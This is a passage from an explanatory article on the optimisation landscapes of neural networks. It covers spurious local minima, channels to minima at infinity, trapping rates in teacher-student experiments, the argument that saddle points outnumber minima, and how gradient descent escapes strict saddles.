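The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input, b(Δ·x), by a gate, φ′(w·x). For the softplus activation, log(1 + eᶻ), the gate is the logistic function, which runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). Some architectures include gated linear units by design, but two ordinary units can only approximate one, and a better approximation requires larger outgoing weights. With b = 1 and c = 0, these weights are ±50 at ε = 0.01 and ±500 at ε = 0.001.

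The remaining possible reduction in loss shrinks in proportion to ε², and the slope along the channel shrinks in proportion to ε³, so each doubling of the outgoing weights cuts the slope to an eighth. Martinelli and colleagues' gradient-flow solvers never stopped in a channel, but 1/ε stayed below a few hundred with a reasonable amount of computation.

Gradient descent with ordinary steps gets stuck much sooner. The channel becomes flatter along its length but steeper across its width, and the sharpness grows as 1/ε². Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, training with learning rate η makes no further progress. Halving ε would require a learning rate four times smaller. The stopping point looks like a flat local minimum unless the weights are examined carefully.

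Channels also occur in larger networks with biases. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases, one to three hidden layers and a standard random initialisation, and found that training had a substantial probability of ending in a channel on every data set they tried. This probability was higher for rougher target functions. Channels appeared in every hidden layer, sometimes in several at once, and some involved three or more units.

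The final training losses in the channels were distributed much like those at ordinary minima with finite weights. Stopping in a channel is therefore no worse than stopping at a typical local minimum of the same networks, although both may be far from the best possible loss. In one small example, the best solution lies at the end of a channel. The target rises in two steps with a shelf between them. A single S-shaped unit fits this shape badly, but an ordinary unit plus a gated linear unit fits it well. Depending on its initial weights, a network with two hidden units and no biases can end on a duplication segment, in a poor channel, or in the channel that leads to the lowest loss.

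For this example, Martinelli and colleagues showed by calculation that the channels end in minima at infinity. For larger networks, their evidence is numerical. The loss kept falling as they repeatedly halved ε and let the other weights readjust. In practice, even a small penalty on large weights stops training partway along a channel. Martinelli and colleagues expect channels in transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but had not yet measured how often they occur there.

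## Proofs that bad minima exist, and how often training finds them

Duplicated hidden units are only one source of spurious minima. A network with no hidden units can have them, and between 1989 and 2022 researchers proved that they exist for broader and broader classes of networks and data. These proofs don't show how often training ends in one. Measuring that requires many runs on a task whose lowest possible loss is known.

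### A single neuron

In the 1980s it was "folk knowledge" that a network without hidden units has no spurious minima, by analogy with ordinary least squares. *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1989) disproved this with 125 training examples for a single unit. The unit has five weights and uses tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Every input is 1 or −1, and every target is 1.

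Eighty of the examples pull the weights towards one point. They consist of five input vectors, each repeated 15 times, plus one copy of the negative of each. The output for a vector's negative is always minus the output for the vector itself, so the unit cannot produce 1 for both. With 15 copies of each vector and one of its negative, the squared error on these examples is smallest when the total input for each vector is ½ ln 15, or about 1.35. Setting all five weights to 1.35 achieves this for all five vectors. The other 45 examples are copies of a single vector with five equal entries. At these weights the unit's output for that vector is almost exactly −1, about as far from the target of 1 as it can be. But the tanh curve is so flat there that the 45 examples have almost no influence on the gradient, and they shift the minimum only slightly. The total squared error at the minimum is about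 199, compared with 125 when all weights are zero and every output is 0.

Sontag and Sussmann did not know whether a much smaller example with binary inputs exists. Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1989) used real-valued inputs and needed only four two-dimensional vectors. Their local minima had a large basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which training ends in that minimum).

*Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (Auer, Herbster and Warmuth, 1996) showed that for one logistic unit with d inputs, squared error and n suitably chosen examples, the loss has at least (n/d)ᵈ local minima, with n/d rounded down. For 100 examples and 10 inputs, that is at least ten billion.

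Auer and colleagues start their construction with a single weight w. If an example has a very large input, the unit saturates as soon as w moves slightly away from zero. The error on this example has a dip close to w = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so adding the example creates a new minimum and leaves the existing minima, which are farther from zero, in place. Repeating this step gives n minima from n examples. For d inputs, they give each example only one nonzero input. The loss is then a sum of d separate functions, one for each weight, and every combination of their minima is a minimum of the sum.

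In both constructions, no choice of weights fits all the examples. Auer and colleagues proved that a single neuron with an increasing activation function has no spurious minima if some choice of weights does, because the loss never decreases along a straight line away from a perfect solution. Cross-entropy loss also rules out spurious minima for a single logistic neuron, because it is convex in the neuron's weights. For output o and target y, this loss is −y log o − (1 − y) log(1 − o). Its derivative with respect to the neuron's total input is o − y, without the factor o(1 − o) that makes the squared error flat when the neuron saturates. Neither the existence of a perfect solution nor the use of cross-entropy rules out spurious minima once a network has a hidden layer.

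### Small data sets that trap a hidden layer

Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, gave a simple example in which training gets stuck even though a solution with zero loss exists. A related example by Bianchini and Gori adds a fifth pattern to XOR, the point (0.5, 0.5) with target 0. This example appears in vdkann's *Local minima in Multilayered Neural Networks*, a demonstration page from 2000.

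A network with two hidden units can solve ordinary XOR in two ways. It can output 1 in a band that contains 01 and 10, or output 0 in a band that contains 00 and 11. The new point lies in the middle of both bands, so only the second solution remains correct. A network that has started to form the first band would have to rotate both of its dividing lines by 90 degrees to reach the second. The demonstration's plots show that training can get stuck at a high error, depending on the initial weights, but plots alone cannot prove that it has reached a local minimum.

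Gori and Tesi also proved that training converges if the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a line, plane or hyperplane separates them. This is a strong restriction, since a network without hidden units can already separate such classes. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, restate a more general theorem from Gori and Tesi's paper. For networks with S-shaped activation functions and squared error, the theorem gives two conditions under which a critical point is a global minimum.

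One condition is that each weight matrix after the first has full column rank, so no hidden layer can be wider than the hidden layer before it. The other is that the gradient for the first layer is zero only when the error signal there is zero for every example. This gradient is a sum over examples of the error signal times the input, so without the condition it could also be zero because the contributions of different examples cancel. If every signal in the first layer is zero, the full-rank condition implies that the signals in the next layer are zero too, and so on up to the output, so the network fits every example.

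Gori and Tesi admitted that the condition on cancellation is "quite hard to understand" in practical terms, and Nguyen and Hein call it the main caveat. The condition holds whenever the input vectors, each extended by a constant 1, are linearly independent. But this is possible with at most d + 1 examples when each has d inputs.

Even a global minimum of the squared error may classify examples wrongly. Brady and colleagues constructed linearly separable data for which the loss's only minimum fails to separate the classes. According to Sontag and Sussmann, a loss that does not penalise outputs for overshooting their targets avoids this problem in networks without hidden units. With such a loss, gradient descent on separable data finds a perfect classification in finitely many steps from any starting point.

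For S-shaped units, the minima in the XOR network with two hidden units lie at infinity, and it was unclear whether other data could produce one at finite weights. In *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016) found data that did, using the same architecture with cross-entropy loss. The search was harder than they expected because their attempts to trap the network in a minimum kept failing. They eventually fixed the weights and used gradient descent to move the data points until the gradient for the weights vanished.

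The result was a set of ten points arranged roughly in a figure of eight. All nine eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive at the minimum, although the smallest is only about 0.0008. The network classifies four of the ten points correctly there, with a loss of 0.578, while another choice of weights gets eight right, with a loss of 0.382. Świrszcz and colleagues conjecture that nine points would not be enough to trap this network.

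### A ReLU network worked by hand

Minima in ReLU networks are much easier to construct. Świrszcz and colleagues use five examples (x, y),

(5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3), (−1, 3),

and a network with one hidden unit, whose output is v·ReLU(wx + b) + c. The loss is the sum of the squared errors.

Suppose training starts with w = 1 and b = −10. The unit's total input is then negative for all five examples, so the unit always outputs zero and the network always outputs c. The derivatives for w and b are zero because the ReLU is flat at negative inputs, and the derivative for v is zero because the unit's output is zero. Only c can change, and it moves to the mean of the targets, 0.6, where the loss is 21.2. The unit still outputs zero after a small change in w or b, so this is a local minimum. Smaller batches would not help, because each example also gives a zero gradient for w, b and v.

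A bad local minimum can also occur when the unit is on for some examples. At w = 1, b = −3, v = 1 and c = 0, the network fits the first three examples exactly. It outputs 0 for the last two, whose targets are −3 and 3, so the loss is 18. The unit is off for these two examples, so only c affects their outputs, and 0 is the best single value for both. Świrszcz and colleagues checked that no small change to the four weights lowers the loss. But the loss is 14 with w = −7, b = −4 and the same v and c. The unit is then on only at x = −1, and the network fits that example exactly. To get from one solution to the other, w has to change sign.

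Świrszcz and colleagues proved a general version of the first trap for ReLU networks of any depth. If every unit in some layer is off for every example, training can do no more than output the mean target. This is not the best solution if the first layer has at least three units and some input has an average target different from the overall mean. Three units are enough because the combination

ReLU(z + 1) − 2 ReLU(z) + ReLU(z − 1)

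is a spike that equals 1 at z = 0 and vanishes for z below −1 or above 1. A network can place this spike on a single input and correct its output there while leaving the others alone.

The chance that a random start lands in this trap depends on the network's width. A unit is off for all five examples if both 5w + b and −w + b are negative, which describes a wedge of about 56 degrees in the plane of w and b. If w and b come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, this happens in about 16 percent of starts. With ten independent units, the probability that all of them are off is about one in a hundred million. The trap exists at every width, but a random start can become very unlikely to land in it as the width grows. Large steps could still push units into it later.

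### Theorems for almost any data set

A more general theorem comes from the opposite extreme, where every unit is on. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proves it for networks with one hidden layer, one output and squared error. The theorem requires at least two hidden units, distinct inputs, and targets that no linear function of the inputs fits exactly. The activation function must consist of two straight pieces that meet at zero and have different slopes, as in the ReLU. Under these conditions, there are infinitely many spurious minima, all with the same loss as the best linear fit.

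Yun and colleagues construct a bad minimum by making the biases so large that every hidden unit has a positive total input on every example. The network then computes a linear function of its inputs, and small changes to the weights only produce other linear functions. If the network already computes the best linear fit, none of these changes can lower the loss. For the five examples above, this minimum has a loss of 21.17, hardly better than outputting the mean. The harder part of the proof shows that other weights give a strictly lower loss, by placing the bend of a unit between examples. The result holds even if the activation function's two slopes are almost equal and the hidden layer has more units than there are examples.

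*On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima* (2022) extends this result to networks of any depth, all sensible loss functions, and every continuous activation function that has a straight segment and is not a polynomial. This excludes S-shaped functions such as the logistic function, which have no straight segment. Ding and colleagues (2019) covered almost all smooth activation functions, but proved only that some choice of targets produces a spurious minimum when the number of inputs is small compared with the square root of the number of examples. For sigmoid units, they extended this to a set of targets with positive volume. A practitioner cannot tell from this whether a given data set's targets belong to that set, whereas the condition of Yun and colleagues is easy to check and almost always holds.

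Christof (2020), in *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems*, traced spurious local minima to the same property that makes networks useful. Under mild conditions, a network can approximate any nonzero list of targets better than by outputting zero everywhere, even if it has far fewer weights than there are examples. A linear model with fewer weights than examples cannot, because for some nonzero targets its best fit is zero everywhere. If a network behaves like such a model near some setting of its weights, that setting can be a local minimum with an output of zero for those targets. The minimum is spurious because other weights fit the targets better. Spurious minima also exist for all targets close enough to these.

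Christof also showed that penalizing large weights does not always eliminate spurious minima. If the activation functions are twice differentiable and there are enough training examples, some combinations of targets and penalty strength still produce spurious minima, and the loss at these minima can be arbitrarily bad.

### Measuring how often training gets trapped

Petzka and Sminchisescu concluded from their examples that it is impossible to prove from the loss alone that gradient descent always reaches a global minimum in deep, fully connected networks. A proof must also use the starting weights, the noise in training or some property of the data. In one such result, cited in Yun and colleagues' survey of earlier work, Du and co-workers proved in 2018 that a small convolutional network can have a spurious minimum, but that gradient descent still reaches the global minimum with a probability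 of at least 1/4.

Success rates on small tasks vary widely. Świrszcz and colleagues trained networks on a distorted version of XOR, in which the four points lie closer to a line. With ReLU units, full-batch gradient descent reached a perfect solution in 16 percent of runs with two hidden units, 66 percent with four and 86 percent with seven. With S-shaped units, it succeeded in 62 percent of runs with two hidden units and in all runs with three or more. These counts do not distinguish runs stuck in minima from runs that were just slow.

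In a teacher-student setup, one network (the student) learns to copy the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can reach zero loss whenever it has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, which makes the outcome easier to interpret. In 2018, Safran and Shamir used this setup with ReLU networks and normally distributed inputs. They found spurious minima when both networks had six or more hidden units, and confirmed them with computer-assisted checks.

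Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out what these minima look like. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, and the output is the sum of the hidden units. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. They use the population loss, which is averaged over all possible inputs rather than a finite training set.

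With normally distributed inputs, this loss depends only on the overlaps (scaled dot products) between the weight vectors of the two networks, so gradient flow reduces to a closed set of equations for the overlaps. With 17 units in each network, Huang and colleagues track only 442 numbers, however many inputs there are.

In the global minimum, each student unit points in the same direction as one teacher unit. In the spurious minima, some student units point against teacher units, which makes them active where they should be inactive. The directions and lengths of the remaining units shift to offset the resulting error. These shifts cancel the gradient that would otherwise turn the reversed units around, so the arrangement is stable.

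The final losses cluster at discrete levels, one for each number of reversed units. For each level, Huang and colleagues reduced the conditions for a critical point to a small set of equations. The solutions predicted losses that closely matched the peaks in their simulations.

They then started gradient flow from 10,000 random settings for a teacher with 17 units and students of three sizes:

| Reversed student units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
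|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The columns for 17 and 18 units do not add up to 100 percent, partly because minima with five or six reversed units also occur.

Huang and colleagues give different figures elsewhere in the same paper. Their comparison of training methods lists success rates of 64.18 percent for 18 student units and only 77.50 percent for 19. Their appendix lists 57.50 percent for 18, with another 5.62 percent of runs reaching no minimum, and has no entry for 19. They do not explain the differences, which might come from unfinished runs or different criteria for success. The benefit of one extra unit is still well supported, since the success rate rises from 13 percent to roughly 57 to 64 percent, but the near-perfect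 result with two extra units is less certain. In its favour, the success rate was 99.48 percent when they also trained the output weights.

The extra unit completely removes the minima with one reversed unit. This fits a 2021 proof by Safran, Yehudai and Shamir that splitting a neuron can turn a spurious minimum of the smaller network into a saddle. Huang and colleagues tested the effect by adding an inactive unit to students at spurious minima and slightly disturbing all the weights. The enlarged students moved away from the minima, while students of the original size stayed near them.

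However, minima with two or more reversed units can still exist. The additional unit is active in these minima, so they are not simply old minima with an idle unit attached, and local tests of the old minima do not detect them.

Training reached the global minimum more often when the student had more units than the teacher, but less often as both networks grew. When they had equally many units, the share of runs that reached it fell from 98.8 percent with 6 units to 66.4 percent with 10 and 5.2 percent with 20. With one extra student unit, the share fell from 99.7 percent for 8 teacher units to 44.2 percent for 19, compared with 7.4 percent when both networks had 19. A practitioner usually cannot measure this extra width, because real data do not come with a teacher whose units can be counted.

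The discrete levels also appeared, though blurred, when the teacher's weight vectors were random and only roughly perpendicular. However, the levels depend on the activation function. Networks with leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of negative inputs, also developed reversed units, but in a few runs with an S-shaped function, Huang and colleagues found local minima without reversed units.

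Some of the simplest bad minima cannot occur when inputs are normally distributed. Without a bias, every ReLU unit with nonzero weights is on for exactly half of all such inputs. It therefore can't be off for all of them, as units are in the construction by Świrszcz and colleagues, or on for all of them, as in the one by Yun and colleagues. The trapping rates therefore describe a different kind of minimum from the ones in those theorems. The population loss also doesn't show how a finite training set would change the rates, but it does describe online training in which every step uses a fresh example. Huang and colleagues showed that, with many inputs and a small enough learning rate, online training follows the same path as gradient flow and can end in the same minima.

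## The argument that large networks have saddle points instead of bad minima

In the previous section's experiments, adding a few hidden units often let training succeed where it had failed. A popular explanation from the mid-2010s is that large networks have hardly any bad minima. When there are millions of directions, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is still high should almost always have at least one direction in which the loss decreases.

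### Counting the signs of eigenvalues

The Hessian of a network with n weights has n eigenvalues. A critical point is a saddle if some eigenvalues are positive and others negative, and a strict, bowl-shaped minimum if all n are positive. If each sign were decided by an independent toss of a fair coin, the chance that all n are positive would be 2^(−n), which is 1 in 1,024 for n = 10.

The eigenvalues of a matrix are not independent, however. A common model is a symmetric matrix filled with normally distributed random numbers centred on zero. Its eigenvalues repel each other, because their joint probability density contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair. For large n, they spread out in a semicircular distribution, with half on each side of zero. Forcing them all to be positive squeezes them together, which lowers the logarithm of the probability by an amount that grows with the number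 of pairs, and hence with n².

Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated this cost by treating the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line. The chance that all are positive falls roughly as exp(−(ln 3/4)n²), which is the same as 3^(−n²/4). For n = 10, this is 3^(−25), or about one in 850 billion. The formula gives only the leading term for large n, so the figure is rough. (For n = 2 it gives one in three, but the exact chance is about 15 percent.)

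### Random landscapes

This calculation treats the Hessian as a random matrix without deriving it from a function. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied the Hessian at critical points of a Gaussian random field. Such a field is a random function on an N-dimensional space whose values are normally distributed, with a correlation that depends only on the distance between points. Physicists use these functions to model glasses and other disordered systems.

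The eigenvalues at a critical point still form a semicircle, but the whole semicircle can shift left or right. This shift doesn't change the distances between eigenvalues, so it doesn't reduce the probability by a factor for each pair. Bray and Dean's formulas imply that the share of critical points that are minima falls roughly as e^(−N). For N = 10, that is about one in 22,000, compared with one in 850 billion.

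The lower the critical point, the further right the semicircle lies and the fewer negative eigenvalues it includes. This is because the field varies around a mean of zero, so a point far below the mean probably lies in a dip, where the surface curves upwards in most directions. Below a certain threshold, almost all critical points are minima. Just above it, the share of negative eigenvalues is about 0.6δ^(3/2), where δ is the height above the threshold divided by the threshold's depth below the mean. At δ = 0.1, the share is only 1.9 percent, but in a million dimensions that would still mean 19,000 descending directions.

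Minima make up a small share of the critical points in this model, but their number can still grow exponentially with N if the region is large enough, and a descent method does not pick critical points at random. The argument therefore depends on how high the minima lie. Most of them have nearly the same height, which does not depend on the size of the region. But the lowest point of the field gets lower as the region grows, so a typical minimum is close in height to the global one only if the region is not too large.

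Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, proved that the size of the region has another effect, with three regimes that depend on how fast its volume grows with the dimension. The critical points form layers in only one of these regimes. In those layers, the height of a critical point is linked to its number of descending directions.

### A curve measured on small networks

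In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues applied this argument to neural networks and tested it. They trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10), both reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. They then searched for critical points with Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function and jumps to the point where that function's gradient is zero. Newton's method can converge to a saddle as easily as to a minimum, which makes it poor for training networks but useful for finding both kinds of critical point.

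For the digits, they ran 200 searches, half starting near weights that a network had passed through during training and half from random weights. For the photographs, they started from 100 networks trained for between 10 and 300 epochs. In both cases, the points they found lay along a curve on which the share of negative eigenvalues rose with the loss. However, the distribution of the eigenvalues was not a semicircle, and many eigenvalues were close to zero.

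Dauphin and colleagues also designed a training method that moves away from saddles by dividing the gradient along each eigenvector by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. They tested it on a deep autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Stochastic gradient descent had stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. After they switched methods, the error fell to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69. This suggests that the network had probably not been in a local minimum, but it does not prove that a saddle had slowed it, since the new method also speeds up progress along directions with slight upward curvature.

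The rising curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that searches for critical points have a local minimum problem of their own. Such a search tries to shrink the gradient to zero, and it can stop where the gradient is merely smaller than at neighbouring points. One of their examples, reduced to a single dimension, is

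f(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x.

The only critical point is x = −3. At x = √2, the slope is 3.34, but it is larger on both sides, so a search for critical points can settle there. Frye and colleagues call such points gradient-flat. In many dimensions, a point is gradient-flat if a small step along the gradient leaves the gradient almost unchanged.

Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on a small autoencoder, using digits reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 percent of the searches reached a likely critical point. Another 28 percent ended in a gradient-flat region, and the rest ended at neither. They plotted the flattest point from each search, keeping only those with small gradients, and got much the same curve as Dauphin and colleagues, even though most of these points were not critical. The few that probably were critical did not fit the curve. They had the same loss as a network with all weights zero,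 but only a small share of negative eigenvalues.

Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient had to be for a point to count as critical, so readers can't tell whether the points they found were critical or only gradient-flat. Frye and colleagues think many were probably gradient-flat. This weakens the evidence that large networks have saddle points instead of bad minima, but it does not refute the claim. However, Frye and colleagues did in one case find a bad local minimum in a network with enough capacity to fit its data perfectly.

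The curve may also have a simpler cause than randomness. For half the squared error and a single output, the Hessian is

H = Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ,

where rᵢ is the error on example i, and gᵢ and Hᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of the network's output on that example. The first sum never has a negative eigenvalue. All downward curvature comes from the second sum, which shrinks along with the errors. Strong downward curvature therefore disappears as the loss approaches zero, whether or not the point is critical.

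Frye and colleagues note that the Hessians of neural networks are typically highly singular, meaning that many of their eigenvalues are zero or nearly so. This is also a difference from the random model, in which eigenvalues have no particular tendency to be zero. When an eigenvalue is exactly zero, its sign doesn't show whether the loss decreases in that direction, so counting signs no longer works.

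### The spin-glass model

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive a random landscape from the network itself. The output of a ReLU network without biases is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path contributes its input value times the product of its weights if all its units are active, and zero otherwise.

To make this sum tractable, Choromanska and colleagues assumed that:

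- the input values on different paths are independent normal variables, although in reality many paths start from the same input
- every path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs
- a network with far fewer distinct weights would give nearly the same predictions
- these distinct weights are spread evenly over the network
- the sum of the squared weights is fixed.

For a network with H layers of weights, the loss then becomes, apart from constants,

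L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H),

where each index runs from 1 to Λ, a number that grows with the network, and the X are independent normal variables. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose spins are irregularly aligned.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had worked out where the critical points of this function lie when Λ is large. Above an energy of −2Λ√((H−1)/H), nearly all of them are saddles with many descending directions. Critical points with few descending directions lie in a band between this energy and the global minimum. The lowest layer of the band contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one descending direction, and so on upwards. The model therefore has a great many local minima, and Choromanska and colleagues claimed that nearly all of them are about equally good.

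As a test, Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 units on the reduced digits. The test losses varied less between runs as the networks grew, even after rescaling. Large networks therefore end up with similar losses, but these may not be close to the lowest possible. In the spin-glass model itself, training gets trapped near the top of the band, and reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues considered this unimportant in practice. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500, so a lower training loss mattered less for new data as networks grew.

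LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) brought the idea to a much wider readership in a review of deep learning in *Nature*. They wrote that local minima are rarely a problem in large networks and that the landscape is full of saddle points. Bengio had co-authored the paper by Dauphin and colleagues, and LeCun had co-authored the one by Choromanska and colleagues.

The theoretical support was weaker than this summary suggests. Choromanska and colleagues described their own assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the targets do not appear in the final formula, so the loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. The formula also lacks the nonlinear activation function. The model therefore cannot reproduce the bad minima of the previous section, which depend on particular targets and on where the units switch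 on and off.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended the approach beyond ReLU but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work uses spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent in many dimensions and no longer tries to derive them from networks.

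Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions but kept the assumption that each path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over which paths are on turns a ReLU network into a linear one, so his result that nonlinear networks have no poor local minima applies to the averaged network. Yun and colleagues later proved that actual ReLU networks with one hidden layer have spurious local minima for almost any data set.

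### Linear networks, where the claim is a theorem

Linear networks, which have no activation functions, can be shown to have no spurious minima without assuming randomness. Baldi and Hornik proved this in 1989 for networks with one hidden layer and squared error, and conjectured that it also holds for deeper networks. As Kawaguchi states it, their theorem requires the network to have as many outputs as inputs, and fewer hidden units than inputs.

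Kawaguchi proved the conjecture for any depth and any layer widths. Let X be the matrix of inputs and Y the matrix of targets, with one column per example. He assumed that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the matrix

Σ = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹XYᵀ

has distinct eigenvalues. Every local minimum is then global, and every other critical point is a saddle.

Later work weakened these conditions. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) requires only that X and Y have full row rank. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) covers every differentiable convex loss, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. The loss has to be differentiable because some convex losses with kinks produce spurious minima.

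The case of one hidden layer shows where the saddles come from. In *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks*, Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele derive the conditions for a critical point by setting the two gradients to zero. At a critical point where the output weights U have full column rank, the network computes the best linear fit, projected onto the space that the columns of U span. If Σ has distinct eigenvalues, this space must also be spanned by eigenvectors of Σ. Each such critical point therefore corresponds to a choice of eigenvectors, and its loss is a constant minus the sum of their eigenvalues.

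Suppose Σ has eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, some linear function fits the data exactly, and the network has a single hidden unit. The unit can capture only one eigenvector. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the critical points are as follows:

| Eigenvalue captured | Total squared error | Descending directions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (global minimum) | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| None (all weights zero) | 6 | 3 |

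A network that has captured the eigenvalue 2 can reduce its loss by turning its weights slightly towards the eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Each larger eigenvalue that it has not captured provides one such descending direction. The loss and the number of descending directions therefore rise together, as in the curve of Dauphin and colleagues, but here the relationship follows from linear algebra rather than chance.

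### What a penalty on the weights changes

The theorem is for the plain squared error, but training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025) classified every critical point of the penalised problem of matching a product of weight matrices to a target matrix. With two matrices, as in a network with one hidden layer, every critical point is still either a global minimum or a strict saddle, but spurious minima can appear with three or more.

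Single weights are enough to show the difference. With two weights, the loss (1 − uv)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²) has Hessian eigenvalues λ + 2 and λ − 2 at the origin, so the origin is a strict saddle for any penalty strength λ below 2. With three weights, the loss is

(1 − uvw)² + (λ/3)(u² + v² + w²).

The penalty raises every Hessian eigenvalue at the origin from 0 to 2λ/3, so any λ > 0 turns this degenerate saddle into a local minimum. For λ = 0.1, the loss is 1 at the origin and about 0.10 at the global minimum, where all three weights are close to 0.99.

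The penalty can also help by removing degenerate saddles. Chen and colleagues proved that, with three or more matrices, these saddles remain only when the product of the penalty strengths takes one of a few exact values. Otherwise every saddle is strict, and gradient descent from a random start almost always ends in a local minimum, though it may be a spurious one.

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, found that all global minima of the same problem compute the same function for almost every target matrix. Above a certain penalty strength, that function is zero. In the three-weight example, the all-zero solution is a bad local minimum when the penalty strength is below about 1.19 and the global minimum when it is above.

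Depth affects how easily training falls into the trap. With λ = 0.1 and three equal positive weights, gradient flow shrinks the weights to zero only if they start below about 0.033. With ten equal positive weights in the product and the same total penalty, λ/10 times the sum of their squares, it shrinks them to zero if they start anywhere below about 0.56.

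## How gradient descent leaves saddle points, and how long it takes

In a linear network trained without a weight penalty, the only critical points above the lowest loss are saddles. Every saddle has a direction in which the loss decreases, but gradient descent follows only the local slope, which is almost zero near the saddle. Whether and how quickly training escapes depends on the kind of saddle and on where training starts.

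### Why a random start misses strict saddles

Close to a critical point, the loss is approximately quadratic. Let xᵢ be the distance from the critical point along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian, and λᵢ the eigenvalue. The slope in that direction is λᵢxᵢ, so one full-batch step with learning rate η replaces xᵢ by

(1 − ηλᵢ)xᵢ.

Suppose η is less than 1/L, where L is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. For a positive eigenvalue, the factor lies between 0 and 1, and the component shrinks. For a negative eigenvalue, the factor is greater than 1, and the component grows at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = −1, it grows by 10 percent per step, so a component of one millionth reaches 1 after 145 steps. Gradient descent can converge to the saddle only if it starts with no component along the negative directions. In a plane with one negative direction, these starting points form a line.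 In general they form a set with no volume (measure zero), so a random start has probability zero of landing in it.

This calculation holds only near the saddle, and a random start is usually far away. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) extends it to the whole landscape. A theorem about dynamical systems guarantees that if training starts near a strict saddle and stays there forever, it started on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. Any run that converges to the saddle must land on this surface after a finite number of steps, so tracing the surface back one step, two steps and so on finds every start that converges to the saddle. Each step back gives a set of measure zero, and the union of these sets also has measure zero.

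Lee and colleagues give the example ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). They state that gradient descent converges to the saddle only from starting points on the x-axis, but some other starting points also lead there. With step size η = 0.1, for example, a start at y = √11 lands exactly on the axis after one step. These additional starting points form curves, so the full set of points that lead to the saddle still has zero area.

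The argument needs η < 1/L, where L now bounds the eigenvalues everywhere. Otherwise, one step could map a region with positive volume onto the failing surface. One step can take two different starting points to the same place only if their gradients differ by 1/η times the distance between them. The bound limits that difference to L times the distance, so this can't happen when η < 1/L.

The 2016 theorem covered only isolated saddles, but duplicated neurons produce whole lines of them. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed this restriction. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) also removed it, and covered several other training methods. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) raised the limit on η to 2/L, provided that the points where a step is not locally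 invertible have measure zero and include no saddles.

Neural networks only partly meet these conditions. The theorems require a loss that is twice differentiable everywhere, and the loss of a ReLU network is not. Even smooth networks may have no finite L, since the sharpness in the two-weight example grows without limit along the curve of minima, though *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* covers some functions without a global bound. The theorems also do not cover runs in which the weights grow forever, and the local minimum that a run reaches may be spurious.

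### Leaving eventually can mean leaving very late

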